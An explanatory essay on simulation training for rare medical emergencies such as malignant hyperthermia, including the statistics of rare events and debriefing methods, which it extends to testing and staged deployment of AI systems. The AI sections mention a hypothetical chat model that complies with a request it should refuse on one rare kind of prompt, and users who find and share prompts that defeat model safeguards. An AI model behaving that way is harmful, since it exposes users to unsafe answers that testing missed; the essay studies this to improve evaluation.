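# Simulation training and testing for rare emergencies, in medicine and for AI systems

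## Rare emergencies, supervised training and simulators

Medical simulation is the practice of clinical work on a stand-in for the patient, such as a plastic torso, an actor or a computer-driven mannequin in a mock operating theatre. Medical schools and hospitals use it for everything from a student's first attempt at placing a breathing tube to the rehearsal of whole surgical teams. One use is to prepare staff for rare critical events, which are emergencies that few practitioners meet and that cause grave harm if staff handle them badly. Instructors stage these emergencies because most doctors see too few real ones to learn from. The evidence on whether simulation makes doctors better at handling real emergencies is rather different from the evidence on whether it shows who is ready for them.

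Malignant hyperthermia, an inherited disorder of skeletal muscle, is a standard example. It usually stays hidden until the patient receives an inhaled anaesthetic vapour or the muscle relaxant succinylcholine. Muscle cells contract by releasing calcium from an internal store. In a susceptible patient, these drugs make the store release calcium faster than the cell can pump it back, so the muscles keep contracting, using up oxygen and producing heat and carbon dioxide. *JSA guideline for management of malignant hyperthermia in 2025* (Tsutsumi, Nagasaka and colleagues, 2026), written for the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists, lists the first signs as an unexplained rise in exhaled carbon dioxide, a fast heartbeat and a stiff jaw. Body temperature can then rise by more than half a degree every 15 minutes, past 40 °C. Dying muscle leaks potassium into the blood, and the heart may stop. In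 the 1960s, 70 to 80 per cent of patients died. The death rate is now 10 per cent or less among patients who receive dantrolene, a drug that reduces the calcium release.

*Malignant Hyperthermia* (Quick, Murthy and colleagues, 2017) presents a teaching case about a 12-year-old boy who weighs 40 kg and comes in for a hernia repair. Nobody in his family has had trouble with an anaesthetic. He receives succinylcholine and then the vapour isoflurane, both of which can trigger malignant hyperthermia. Suppose the anaesthetist is a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, who has never seen the disorder. When the carbon dioxide reading starts to climb, more common explanations, such as too little ventilation, come to mind first. Yet Tsutsumi and colleagues advise treating immediately, without waiting for a definite diagnosis. The resident has to stop the vapour, switch to intravenous drugs,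 call for help, ask the surgeon to finish quickly and ventilate with pure oxygen at twice the normal rate or more. Somebody has to mix the dantrolene, adding 60 ml of sterile water to each 20 mg vial and shaking it until clear. A dose of 2 mg per kilogram takes four vials for this boy and eight for an 80 kg adult. The resident also has to avoid calcium channel blockers, which doctors use for some abnormal heart rhythms, because they can cause cardiac arrest in combination with dantrolene.

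Senior staff may not know these steps either. *National insights on malignant hyperthermia* surveyed 395 Italian anaesthetists with an average of 20 years' experience. Of these, 31 per cent had managed a case, and only 66 per cent correctly chose sterile water as the solvent. They might do better in an operating theatre, where the instructions may be to hand, but *Development of a malignant hyperthermia protocol* found similar gaps in the operating rooms of eleven hospitals in one region. Most staff had never treated the disorder and did not know how to dissolve the drug. Four of the hospitals held fewer than 36 vials, the stock that European guidance recommends keeping immediately available.

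### Residency and graduated autonomy

Residency is the period of supervised hospital work between medical school and independent practice. In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the requirements for it. *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (ACGME, 2026) defines three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is physically present for the key parts of the case or, in some programmes, watches over a video link. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is elsewhere but immediately available. Under "oversight", the senior doctor reviews the case afterwards and gives feedback. First-year residents begin with a supervisor in the room. The programme director and faculty then give each resident more authority as they judge, against specific criteria, that the resident is ready for it. ACGME expects supervision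 to decrease as residents gain experience, even for the same condition or procedure, though supervisors can increase it again for an urgent or risky case.

Supervised training works well for situations that occur often. A supervisor who has watched a resident anaesthetise two hundred patients can reasonably leave the room during the next routine operation. But those cases provide almost no evidence of whether the resident would recognise malignant hyperthermia, a rare disorder, because none of those patients is likely to have developed it.

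The gap is narrower than it may seem, because residents treat high potassium, acidosis and unstable circulation from other causes, and much of that skill carries over. ACGME also requires programmes to specify when a resident must contact a supervisor. But a resident can follow such a rule only after noticing that something unusual is happening, which is the hard part here. The supervisor who answers may be among the majority who have never managed a case, and the duty to call ends with residency.

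### Kinds of simulator

A part-task trainer reproduces only the part of the patient needed for one task, such as a head and neck for placing breathing tubes, a lower back for epidurals, or a torso for chest compressions. It lets a trainee repeat a manual skill many times at low cost.

Actors can play a frightened parent convincingly, which manikins cannot, but they cannot produce a rising carbon dioxide trace. The neurologist Howard Barrows presented a simulated patient to students at the University of Southern California in 1963, "to much resistance" according to UMass Chan Medical School's *continuing innovations in the use of simulation for medical education*. Medical educators now call actors in this role standardised patients and use them to teach and examine history-taking and difficult conversations.

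To train clinicians for rare emergencies, instructors use a computer-driven mannequin that breathes, has pulses and heart sounds, and sends live readings to a monitor. Software or a hidden operator changes those readings in response to what the trainee does. High-fidelity simulation places the mannequin in a replica of the workplace with a full team around it. According to Mayo Clinic's *History of Anesthesia Simulation* (2024), the learner has to notice the problem, diagnose it, treat it and manage the people in the room.

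Simulators do not always match real patients. *Improving Patient Safety through Simulation Training in Anesthesiology* (Green, Tariq and Green, 2016) reviews a trial that compared two widely used mannequins with patients. Ventilation through a face mask failed in 60 per cent of attempts on one mannequin, 2.5 per cent in patients and none on the other mannequin. A different team found that after breathing stops, the oxygen reading on a third mannequin falls much later than a person's does, so trainees who learn timing from it could overestimate how long they have to act. More expensive simulators do not reliably teach better. Prices ranged from about $100 for software to more than $50,000 for a mannequin, but in several small trials, residents who practised intubation or epidurals on simple models did about as well as those who used elaborate ones.

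The remaining type is in situ simulation. *Detecting latent safety threats in an interprofessional training* (Couto, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) defines it as care teams practising where they normally treat patients. Such a drill tests the building and its equipment storage as well as the staff, so it can reveal problems that a hospital can fix without training anyone. In *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation*, a team ran 74 mock cardiac arrests over 24 months, one of them in the hospital lobby, and counted 106 distinct hazards that nobody had yet dealt with. Staff could not find the defibrillator or the kit for giving drugs through a needle into bone, and in some drills no one was clearly in charge.

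Training for malignant hyperthermia can use nearly all of these kinds of simulation. A nurse can practise dissolving dantrolene at a bench with a few expired vials. To practise recognising the disorder, staff need a mannequin and a monitor. Only a drill in the hospital's own theatre would reveal, for example, that the drug is stored two floors away.

### From Resusci Anne to crisis courses

Modern medical simulation began with resuscitation. In the 1950s the anaesthetist Peter Safar showed, on volunteers paralysed with drugs, that one person can keep another alive by mouth-to-mouth breathing. He then worked with the Norwegian toymaker Åsmund Laerdal on Resusci Anne, a doll for teaching the technique. Laerdal's company, which still makes the doll, dates its introduction to 1960 in *CPR Manikins*. Later in the 1960s Stephen Abrahamson and J. Samuel Denson, working with aerospace engineers in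 California, built Sim One, a computer-controlled mannequin whose chest moved, eyes blinked and pupils widened and narrowed. It had few direct successors because it was expensive and could not be mass-produced with the technology of the day. Harvey, a more specialised mannequin from the University of Miami, reproduced the pulses and heart sounds of some 27 cardiac conditions. Green and colleagues place its origin around the time of Sim One, but *Simulation in resuscitation teaching and training, an evidence based practice review* dates the first prototype to 1976.

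David Gaba, an anaesthetist at Stanford University, built the system that much of today's practice descends from. StatPearls' *Simulation Training and Skill Assessment in Anesthesiology* (2023) dates it to 1986; Green and colleagues date a version named CASE 1.2 to 1987. The system sent signals to real operating-theatre monitors. A director behind the scenes ran a script that set the effects of routine actions and the timing of planned mishaps, and could override it at any point. In 1988, Gaba and his colleague Anthony DeAnda reported that 21 people who tried the system judged it highly realistic, although the mannequin could not move and gave few physical signs, some of them confusing.

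Airlines had been training cockpit crews in crew resource management, which concerns decisions and teamwork more than flying skill. In *Simulation-Based Training in Anesthesia Crisis Resource Management (ACRM)*, Gaba, Howard and colleagues (2001) saw the same complexity and fast-changing conditions in anaesthesia, and gaps in how clinicians prepared for them. They adapted the airlines' approach as crisis resource management (CRM), the skills of using people, equipment and information well in an emergency. According to Gaba (1995), in *Simulator Training in Anesthesia Growing Rapidly*, the Stanford group wrote its curriculum in 1989 and 1990 and held two prototype courses in the autumn of 1990. A Harvard team came to take the course in 1991. Boston opened a dedicated centre in January 1994, and 262 physicians attended its workshops in the first year. Toronto followed in 1995.

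Training programmes adopted simulation well before there was proof that it worked. Gaba wrote that many centres concentrated on crisis training "because of the perception that it offers a high potential impact". From July 2011, ACGME required every anaesthesia resident to take part in at least one simulated clinical experience a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anesthesiology Residency Programs to Include Required Simulation Training*. Five years later, Green and colleagues, who favour simulation, still could not point to a demonstrable improvement in patient outcomes.

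### Training, assessment and certification

In 1988, Gaba and DeAnda listed both training and certification as uses for their simulator. People have conflated the two ever since, although they require different evidence.

Simulation trains people if staff who practise do better than they otherwise would have. Showing this requires comparing them with similar staff who did not practise, or at least with their own earlier performance. Higher scores in the next simulation are only partial evidence, since people also get used to the mannequin. The aim is transfer, meaning that performance in the simulator carries over to real work. For a rare emergency the effect also has to last, because the patient may arrive years after the course. Participants' own reports are weak evidence of improvement. By 2014 more than 2,700 US anaesthetists had taken a simulation course towards keeping their certificates,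 and 94 per cent reported changing at least one thing in their practice, according to StatPearls. This is good evidence that they took the course seriously, but it does not show that the changes were improvements.

Assessment uses the same equipment to measure performance, and it can succeed without anyone improving. Two examiners who watch the same performance should give it nearly the same score. A doctor's scores should also be fairly consistent across scenarios (each a single scripted emergency); otherwise they depend more on the scenario than on the doctor. The scores must also match how the same doctors perform with real patients. This is very hard to check for malignant hyperthermia because there are so few real cases to compare with the simulated ones.

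Certification adds a decision: this person may now work without supervision. A certifying board needs a pass mark, and some idea of how many unsafe doctors would get over it and how many safe ones would not. The quantity that matters most is the conditional failure rate, meaning how often a person fails once the emergency has occurred. Multiplying it by how often the emergency occurs gives the rate of mishandled emergencies:

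$$P(\text{mishandled emergency}) = P(\text{emergency}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{emergency})$$

A simulator provides evidence only about the second factor, since the instructor decides when the emergency happens. A single scenario provides little evidence even about that. A doctor who would mishandle one such emergency in five passes a single test four times out of five, and passes all of three independent tests about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

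American anaesthesia uses simulation in all these roles. The annual exercise for residents requires only that they take part, which is consistent with using simulation for training. Since 2018, however, the American Board of Anesthesiology has included short staged encounters, scored by examiners, in its certifying examination, so certification now depends partly on how well a candidate performs in a simulated setting.

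Some regulators now grant autonomy to AI systems much as hospitals grant it to residents. In a staged deployment, a developer releases a system to more users or for wider tasks in steps, each depending on the record so far. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed to such a plan with Legion, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs. For the first 250 requests, a physician reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and physicians must agree with the AI more than 98 per cent of the time. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions are sent, with a threshold of 99 per cent, and then review random samples each month. The AI must hand the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. This list serves the same purpose as a resident's rules for calling the supervisor, and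 both help only if the resident or the system recognises the case. Physicians could also agree with the AI on nearly all of 1,250 mostly routine renewals without the system ever facing a tail event, which is an event so improbable that ordinary testing or early use is unlikely to include it. Developers can simulate these events, as Gaba did for anaesthetists. Using the results to justify letting the system work alone is a claim about certification, and evidence that the system improved with practice is not enough to support it.

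## How often a trainee or a deployed AI system meets a rare event

### What residents' logs contain

Emergency medicine residents in the United States log the procedures they perform, because they need a minimum number of each to graduate. Gottlieb, Jordan and colleagues collected the logs of 881 residents who graduated from eight programmes between 2013 and 2022 for *Trends in emergency medicine resident procedural reporting over a 10-year period* (2023). The average resident had logged 142 resuscitations of adults with a medical illness and 85 intubations, but only seven uses of cardiac pacing (electrical pulses that drive a slow heart), six cricothyroidotomies (cutting into the windpipe through the front of the neck) and four pericardiocenteses (draining fluid that is compressing the heart).

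Even these small numbers probably overstate how often residents did the procedures on patients, because the logging software did not separate real procedures from simulated ones. Averages for the rarest procedures stayed close to the required minimum and varied little, while those for common procedures were far above it. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that programmes teach the rarest procedures almost entirely by simulation. Bucher, Bryczkowski and colleagues (2018), in *Procedure rates performed by emergency medicine residents*, had the same problem at a single hospital, where residents logged about one cricothyroidotomy and 0.7 pericardiocenteses each per year. For the first two and a half years, the programme recorded real and simulated procedures together.

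*2028 Emergency Medicine Defined Key Index Procedure Minimums* (2026), from the accreditor ACGME, requires three surgical airways (cricothyroidotomies), three pericardiocenteses and six cardiac pacings. Residents may do all of them on a simulator, so they can graduate without performing any on a patient. They may also simulate all three required intubations and all four resuscitations of newborns. For common procedures, they may simulate only 15 of the 50 adult intubations and none of the 20 reductions of fractures and dislocations. Allowing simulation is a sensible way to guarantee some practice, but a completed log is no evidence that the resident has met the real emergency. ACGME leaves it to each programme to judge whether the resident is competent.

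Diagnoses follow a similar pattern. Preiksaitis, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Emergency Medicine Residency Learning Curves Using Natural Language Processing*, used a language model to match the notes of 62 Stanford residents to a standard list of 895 clinical topics. In the first year, the average resident had 446 patient encounters and met 377 of the topics. In the fourth year, the average resident had 1,528 encounters but met only 51 new topics. By graduation, after 3,940 encounters, the average resident had met 63 per cent of the list. The true share is higher, because residents spent about a third of their emergency department time at two hospitals whose records the team did not have. But residents were meeting few new topics by the end, so a few hundred more patients would not have covered the rest of the list.

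Residents in the same programme can also have quite different experience. Jewell, Hummel and colleagues (2024) found in *Substantial Variation Exists in Clinical Exposure to Chief Complaints Among Residents* that the busiest of 69 residents at a Midwestern programme saw 4,053 patients and the least busy saw 2,595.

### Cardiac arrests and failed airways

The UK's seventh National Audit Project (NAP7) collected reports of cardiac arrest around the time of surgery for a year. Armstrong, Nolan and Soar, in *Perioperative cardiac arrest case reports*, counted 881, or about 3 in every 10,000 anaesthetics. A US registry cited in *Adult perioperative cardiac arrest* had 5.6 per 10,000. The rate depends heavily on the kind of procedure. *Characteristics and neurological survival following intraoperative cardiac arrest* reports 5.8 arrests per 10,000 planned procedures and 17.5 per 10,000 emergency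 ones at one Swiss hospital.

Most anaesthetists meet a cardiac arrest at some point. In *NAP7 Individual Anaesthetists' Baseline Survey*, Kursumovic, Cook and colleagues heard from 10,746 UK staff with a median of 13 years' experience. Of these, 46 per cent had been involved in an arrest in the previous two years, and 85 per cent at some point in their career. These shares are surprisingly high, because at the audit's rate the whole country would have about 1,760 arrests in two years, yet 4,806 respondents recalled being at one. Much of the difference probably arises because the survey also counted colleagues who came to help. Faulty memory and arrests that hospitals failed to report may explain some of the rest.

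Complete failure of the airway is rarer. The Royal College of Anaesthetists estimates that intubation fails in around 1 in 2,000 routine cases, but the anaesthetist can usually get oxygen in by another route. Oglesby and Cook, in *Airway and respiratory complications associated with perioperative cardiac arrest*, estimate that every route fails, or someone has to cut into the neck, in 1 in 8,370 cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1 in 2,296 to 1 in 30,519, because the estimate corresponds to only about two events among some 17,000 general anaesthetics. They also cite a much larger count from twelve hospitals in Australia and New Zealand, where staff cut into the neck three times in 131,233 cases, or about 1 in 44,000.

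### The chance of meeting malignant hyperthermia

Malignant hyperthermia is rarer again. MHAUS, the Malignant Hyperthermia Association of the United States, gives a rate of about 1 in 100,000 operations in adults and 1 in 30,000 in children, and says that the exact incidence is unknown. Suppose that each anaesthetic independently has a probability *p* of setting off the disorder. The chance that *n* anaesthetics contain no case is $(1-p)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-np}$ when *p* is small. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore

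$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If an emergency occurs in 1 in 100,000 anaesthetics, a resident who gives 1,500 anaesthetics can expect 0.015 cases and has a 1.5 per cent chance of meeting at least one, using the Poisson approximation. Over a career of 25,000 anaesthetics, the expected number is 0.25 and the chance is 22 per cent.

Neither the incidence of malignant hyperthermia nor the caseload is well established. Rosenberg, Pollock and colleagues (2015), in *Malignant hyperthermia: a review*, give a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250,000. Cieniewicz and Trzebicki (2023), in *Malignant hyperthermia in Poland*, estimated about 1 in 350,000 from a survey of 238 Polish departments, which reported ten episodes from 2014 to 2019. Such counts may well be too low, which *Real Evidence and Misconceptions about Malignant Hyperthermia in Children* attributes to frequent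 misdiagnosis, poor reporting to registries and doctors' reluctance to publish adverse events. The chance of meeting a case also varies widely between doctors, because children react more often than adults and susceptible families cluster in certain places, including Wisconsin and West Virginia.

A caseload of 1,500 is about right for a residency. The nearest published count is for student nurse anaesthetists, who averaged 1,107 to 1,145 cases in the University of Iowa's *Average case numbers for select experiences for SRNA cohorts 2023-2025* (2025). Only about 800 of those were general anaesthetics, the kind that can involve a triggering drug.

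A career total of 25,000 anaesthetics is plausible in the United States but looks high for Britain. The 408 providers in the US registry recorded 1.69 million cases from 2010 to 2013, or about 1,000 each per year, which would total 25,000 in 25 years. In the UK, 881 cardiac arrests at a rate of 3 per 10,000 anaesthetics imply nearly 3 million anaesthetics a year. Kursumovic and colleagues used 15,071 staff as their denominator, which gives about 200 anaesthetics each per year, or 6,000 in 30 years. This British figure is somewhat too low because two anaesthetists often share a patient.

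The chance of meeting at least one case depends on both assumptions:

| Assumed incidence | 1,500 anaesthetics | 6,000 anaesthetics | 25,000 anaesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (top of the range in Rosenberg and colleagues) | 14% | 45% | 92% |
| 1 in 30,000 (MHAUS, children) | 4.9% | 18% | 57% |
| 1 in 100,000 (MHAUS, adults) | 1.5% | 5.8% | 22% |
| 1 in 250,000 (bottom of the range in Rosenberg and colleagues) | 0.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% |
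| 1 in 350,000 (Cieniewicz and Trzebicki) | 0.4% | 1.7% | 6.9% |

Surveys of anaesthetists fit the middle of this table reasonably well. In a Portuguese survey by Teles, Silva and colleagues (2023), *Practice of debriefing of critical events*, 2 of 76 trainees (3 per cent) and 12 of 110 consultants (11 per cent) had witnessed malignant hyperthermia. In the Italian survey of anaesthetists with an average of 20 years' experience, 31 per cent had managed a case. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the 11 and 31 per cent figures correspond to roughly 12,000 and 37,000 anaesthetics per anaesthetist. Both surveys may overstate how common cases are, since several people can witness one crisis and those who have seen one may be keener to answer. Under nearly any of these assumptions, a resident will most likely finish training without seeing a case.

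### What a clean record proves

The scarcity of cases also limits what a supervisor can infer from a record with no failures in it. Suppose that a doctor fails with probability *q* on each trial. The chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on *q* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Since $\ln(1-q) \approx -q$ when *q* is small,

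$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not occurred in *n* trials. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no occurrences would be less than 5 per cent. Komasawa, Berg and Minami (2018), in *Problem-based learning for anesthesia resident operating room crisis management training*, surveyed 35 residents in Japan with an average of seven years' clinical experience, none of whom had met a cardiac arrest from malignant hyperthermia. If those residents were a random sample, the upper limit is 3/35, so as many as about 9 per cent of such residents might have met one.

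For a resident who has given 1,500 anaesthetics without mishandling an emergency, the upper bound on the rate of mishandled emergencies is 3/1,500, or one in 500 anaesthetics. If the resident would mishandle every case of malignant hyperthermia, that would add only one in 100,000 to the rate, which is 200 times smaller than the bound and far too small to show up in the record.

### Testing the response separately from the event

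Simulation avoids the wait because it can measure the conditional failure rate however rarely the emergency occurs. Suppose a hospital wants 95 per cent confidence that a clinician's conditional failure rate is below 10 per cent. A clinician who fails one time in ten would complete 28 scenarios without a failure 5.2 per cent of the time and 29 scenarios 4.7 per cent of the time, so 29 scenarios without a failure are enough. If the emergency occurs once in 100,000 anaesthetics, collecting 29 real cases would take about 2.9 million anaesthetics, which is roughly a year's work for the whole United Kingdom or 116 careers of 25,000 anaesthetics each.

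Twenty-nine scenarios is still a lot for one clinician, and good clinicians would often fail at least one. Someone whose true failure rate is 5 per cent, well within the standard, has only a 23 per cent chance of passing all 29. If the hospital plans from the start to allow one failure, it needs 46 scenarios. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent, it needs 299 scenarios with no failures.

The overall risk also remains uncertain because the rate of the emergency has to come from registries, and published estimates for malignant hyperthermia differ by a factor of 35. If staff mishandled exactly 10 per cent of cases, the overall rate would be between one mishandled case per 100,000 anaesthetics and one per 3.5 million.

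The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail. Repeated runs by one clinician break both assumptions. The clinician learns, and by the third case of malignant hyperthermia will suspect it as soon as the carbon dioxide rises. Nothing prompts that suspicion in a real theatre after years of ordinary cases. Runs by the same person also tend to succeed or fail together, because someone who believes that saline dissolves dantrolene will use saline every time until somebody corrects them.

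This matters most when a hospital wants to assess its staff as a whole. Suppose one anaesthetist in five would always fail and the others never would, so the conditional failure rate across the department is 20 per cent. If the hospital picks one anaesthetist at random and runs 29 scenarios, the chance of a perfect record is 80 per cent. If it picks 29 anaesthetists at random from a large staff and tests each once, the chance is about 0.15 per cent. Testing many people once gives far better evidence about the department, but it says little about whether any particular anaesthetist is ready to work alone. The hospital needs many scenarios per person to judge that, varied enough that passing one does not reveal how to pass the next.

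### The same arithmetic for AI systems

An AI system can handle far more cases than any doctor. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that is likely to comply with a request it should refuse when it receives one particular kind of prompt, which makes up one in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one of these prompts, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. An anaesthetist may well never see a case of malignant hyperthermia in a whole career, but the developer of a widely used model has to assume that events a thousand times rarer will happen.

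A test without failures offers little reassurance at this scale. By the rule of three, a million prompts without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in a million, which would still allow 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts. To lower the bound to one in 100 million, the developer would need about 300 million test prompts without a failure. The same rule gives the number of failure-free miles a self-driving car would need to demonstrate that it is safe.

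Staged deployment adds trials, but the early stages are too small to reveal many rare events. If a dangerous kind of request reaches Utah's prescription system once in 10,000 renewals, the first 1,250 renewals have only a 12 per cent chance of including one. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, a first stage of ten million prompts would have about a 10 per cent chance of producing a bad answer, and a later stage of a billion would produce about ten. At that later stage, real users receive the bad answers, and the developer learns of the problem only if somebody notices and reports it.

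Splitting the risk in two also helps with AI systems, at least when the developer knows which event to worry about. If the concern is a patient who hints at suicide while asking for a refill, testers can write several hundred such requests and measure how often the system fails to hand the patient to a human. Unlike a clinician, a model that starts each conversation afresh does not learn from the previous test, so testers can repeat the emergency as often as they like. But rewordings of one request are not independent trials, because a model that misreads one will probably misread many of the others. Failures in deployment are correlated too, because every copy of a model has the same gaps in its knowledge, whereas the gaps may differ from one anaesthetist to another.

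The split is harder to use when nobody knows in advance what the event is. Anaesthetists can define malignant hyperthermia by what happens in the patient's muscles, whether or not the doctor copes. The dangerous prompt in the chat example can't be defined separately from the response, because it is dangerous only if this particular model responds badly to it. Testers cannot stage an event they have not thought of, and ordinary prompts may not reveal it. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common ones can be accurate. Deliberately searching for prompts that cause failures makes the failures easier to find, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that setting off many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

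The rate of a rare event is also less stable for AI than for anaesthesia. Some users look for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, whereas patients do not seek out drugs that will trigger malignant hyperthermia. Users can also post the prompts they find, so a prompt that was one in 100 million can become much more common within days.

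## How a simulated emergency is run and what it teaches

An instructor who stages malignant hyperthermia can teach the treatment of that disorder, down to which fluid dissolves dantrolene. The instructor can also teach how to work with a team under pressure, which should help in any emergency, including ones that nobody has staged. The original Stanford course covered the medical details of each case but, as Gaba described it, concentrated on leadership, communication and other general principles. *Crew Resource Management and its Applications in Medicine* explains that these skills are taught separately because training in particular tasks does not deal with errors of communication and decision-making.

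### Crisis resource management

Clinicians often hesitate to call for help. LITFL's *Crisis Resource Management (CRM)*, a page on a critical care teaching site, lists fear of criticism and of losing face among the barriers, and recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a call. Calling early makes it less likely that one person will struggle alone until it is too late for a colleague to help. Gandotra and Santos (2024), in *Nontechnical Skills and Crisis Resource Management in the Operating Room*, write that calling early affects the patient's outcome more than anything else, but cite no study for this. In *Simulation-based Assessment of the Management of Critical Events by Board-certified Anesthesiologists*, those who called for help in simulated emergencies performed better, but this may be because good anaesthetists are more willing to call.

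In a team without a named leader, several capable people can each treat part of the problem while nobody follows the whole. Gandotra and Santos want the leader, who need not be the most senior person present, to stay "hands-free". Someone threading a line into an artery cannot also watch the monitor. A hands-free leader can assign tasks, which guards against overloading one person and against gaps, such as two people looking for ice while nobody fetches the dantrolene.

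When a leader calls out an instruction to a whole room, nobody may take it as meant for them. *Flexible knowledge repertoires* describes the remedy, closed-loop communication, in which the leader addresses one team member, that person responds, and the leader confirms that the message arrived correctly. If a nurse repeats "nine vials", the leader can confirm the number or correct it before a mistake affects the patient. In *Communication Improves Diagnosis and Therapeutic Management in a Simulation-Based Scenario*, 40 anaesthetists managed a simulated case of malignant hyperthermia. Those who closed more loops diagnosed and treated the patient faster, but how much they talked made no difference. This is a correlation, so it does not show that teaching people to close loops would speed them up.

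Re-examining the diagnosis guards against fixation, which means sticking with a first explanation or a failing technique despite evidence against it. An anaesthetist who has decided the patient is breathing too little may keep adjusting the ventilator while the patient's muscles stiffen. Some teams build in a prompt to reconsider. *Airway Management in the ICU and Emergency Department in Resource-Limited Settings* recommends a time check 20 seconds into an attempt to see the windpipe for placing a tube.

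Checklists guard against forgetting. *Use of Cognitive Aids* points out that memory and judgement can both get worse under stress. A doctor who could recite the treatment in an examination may therefore leave out a step in the operating theatre. Gaba's group saw this repeatedly in the simulator. According to the Stanford Anesthesia Cognitive Aid Program, the group responded with pocket cards for crises, which preceded the current emergency manual.

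### Preparing and running the case

The instructor first chooses an event that suits the trainees' level. *Creation of Simulation-Based Curriculum of Perioperative Emergencies for Residents in Anesthesiology* (Kazior, Ianchulev and colleagues, 2021) describes a curriculum in which residents in their second year after medical school managed simulated cases of anaphylaxis, malignant hyperthermia or a heart attack. More senior residents managed simulated cases of an air bubble in the veins, poisoning by local anaesthetic or heavy bleeding in childbirth.

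The instructor then writes the patient's history, the vital signs at each stage and how they respond to treatment. In a British script, Shanmuha's *Malignant Hyperthermia* (2015), exhaled carbon dioxide rises from 4.5 to 8.5 kilopascals over five minutes. It stays at 8.5 if the trainee takes control of the patient's breathing, and otherwise rises to 12. The instructor can also choose the difficulty. In the easiest version the patient stabilises with the right treatment, and in the hardest the potassium stays high and causes dangerous heart rhythms.

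Other events happen whatever the trainee does. *Assessment of Clinical Performance During Simulated Crises* (Gaba, Howard and colleagues, 1998) describes a scenario in which a patient with heart disease goes into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that pumps no blood, after about 15 minutes regardless of earlier treatment. Every participant therefore has to manage a cardiac arrest, which makes performances easier to compare. But a trainee who treated the warning signs correctly may conclude that the treatment does not work.

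Staff in scripted roles provide much of what the mannequin cannot. As Gaba and colleagues described it in 2001, the Stanford course trained members of a single profession to work in teams, so somebody else had to play the surgeon. In Toronto, real surgeons and nurses took the course alongside the anaesthetists. Staff in scripted roles can also withdraw support. Shanmuha's case opens with the consultant leaving to see the next patient and a trainee taking over an anaesthetic that someone else began. An instructor on the telephone can later tell the team where to find the guidelines and the dantrolene, or send in more staff.

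Before the case starts, the instructor briefs the participants on its purpose, the ground rules and what will happen in the debriefing. Fanning and Gaba (2007), in *The Role of Debriefing in Simulation-Based Learning*, cite a survey in which about half the participants found simulation stressful and intimidating, and a similar share feared the judgement of the educator and their peers. In *The effects of active (hot-seat) versus observer roles during simulation-based training*, instructors promised confidentiality, gave a 15-minute talk on CRM and ran a game with tennis balls to show how a group loses coordination as chaos increases. They then showed everyone the room, the equipment and what the mannequin could do. This last step is worth the time because an instructor could easily mistake confusion about the equipment for poor crisis management. One of Kazior and colleagues' residents reported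 being confused by an unfamiliar ventilator.

Once the case is running, the instructor mostly lets the trainee manage it, even when the trainee makes mistakes. Kazior and colleagues put one resident in charge while the others watched from another room, and the resident could call them in to help. *Anesthesia crisis resource management training* (Howard, Gaba and colleagues, 1992) describes the founding course, in which participants spent two hours in the simulator and then reviewed a videotape of what they had done.

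### Debriefing with good judgment

Fanning and Gaba divide a typical debriefing into describing what happened, analysing it and applying the lessons to real work. The person who was in charge during the event is often still absorbed in it and gets stuck on the description, so a facilitator needs to move the discussion on.

The facilitator also has to decide how to raise mistakes. *There's No Such Thing as "Nonjudgmental" Debriefing* (Rudolph, Simon and colleagues, 2006) describes a method called debriefing with good judgment. The method is based on the idea that people's "frames", meaning their assumptions, knowledge and feelings about a situation, lead to their actions, which lead to results. An instructor can see the actions and results but has to ask about the frames. Most mistakes make sense given the frame behind them, so correcting the action alone may leave the cause in place.

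Their main example is a trainee called Damon, who left an unresponsive patient to search for a bag and mask while the oxygen level fell. A harsh instructor might express disbelief at the delay. Damon would know what the instructor thought, but might feel humiliated, and the instructor would not learn the reason for the delay. A gentler instructor might ask what the oxygen reading was when Damon walked away. Rudolph and colleagues think this often works no better, because the trainee can tell that the instructor is hiding a criticism and has to guess what it is.

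They recommend pairing "advocacy" with "inquiry". The instructor says what Damon did and why it was a concern, then asks with real curiosity how Damon saw the situation. In the actual debriefing, Damon answered that breathing comes before circulation, so getting the equipment had to come first. Damon assumed that nobody can help a patient breathe without a bag and mask. The group could then discuss alternatives, such as blowing through a mask or letting oxygen flow in passively. Telling Damon to be quicker would not have addressed the problem, since a faster search for the same equipment could also have failed.

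Rudolph and colleagues used the gentler style for years, but gave it up when they noticed they were telling trainees to discuss mistakes openly while avoiding the subject in their own debriefings. In *Debriefing with Good Judgment* (Rudolph, Simon and colleagues, 2007), they add that an instructor who keeps quiet withholds information from the trainee and the hospital that could improve their work.

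These two papers support the method with their authors' experience of about 2,000 debriefings and earlier research on business managers. They don't compare it with other methods. Most instructors become competent after about two days of teaching and practice. The method assumes that the trainee means well, and it can fail where trainees feel unable to contradict a senior person. If an instructor seriously doubts someone's clinical judgement, Rudolph and colleagues recommend discussing this in a separate conversation. An examiner would find the method hard to use, because a trainee whose certificate depends on the session has good reason not to volunteer a mistaken belief.

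### Malignant hyperthermia, minute by minute

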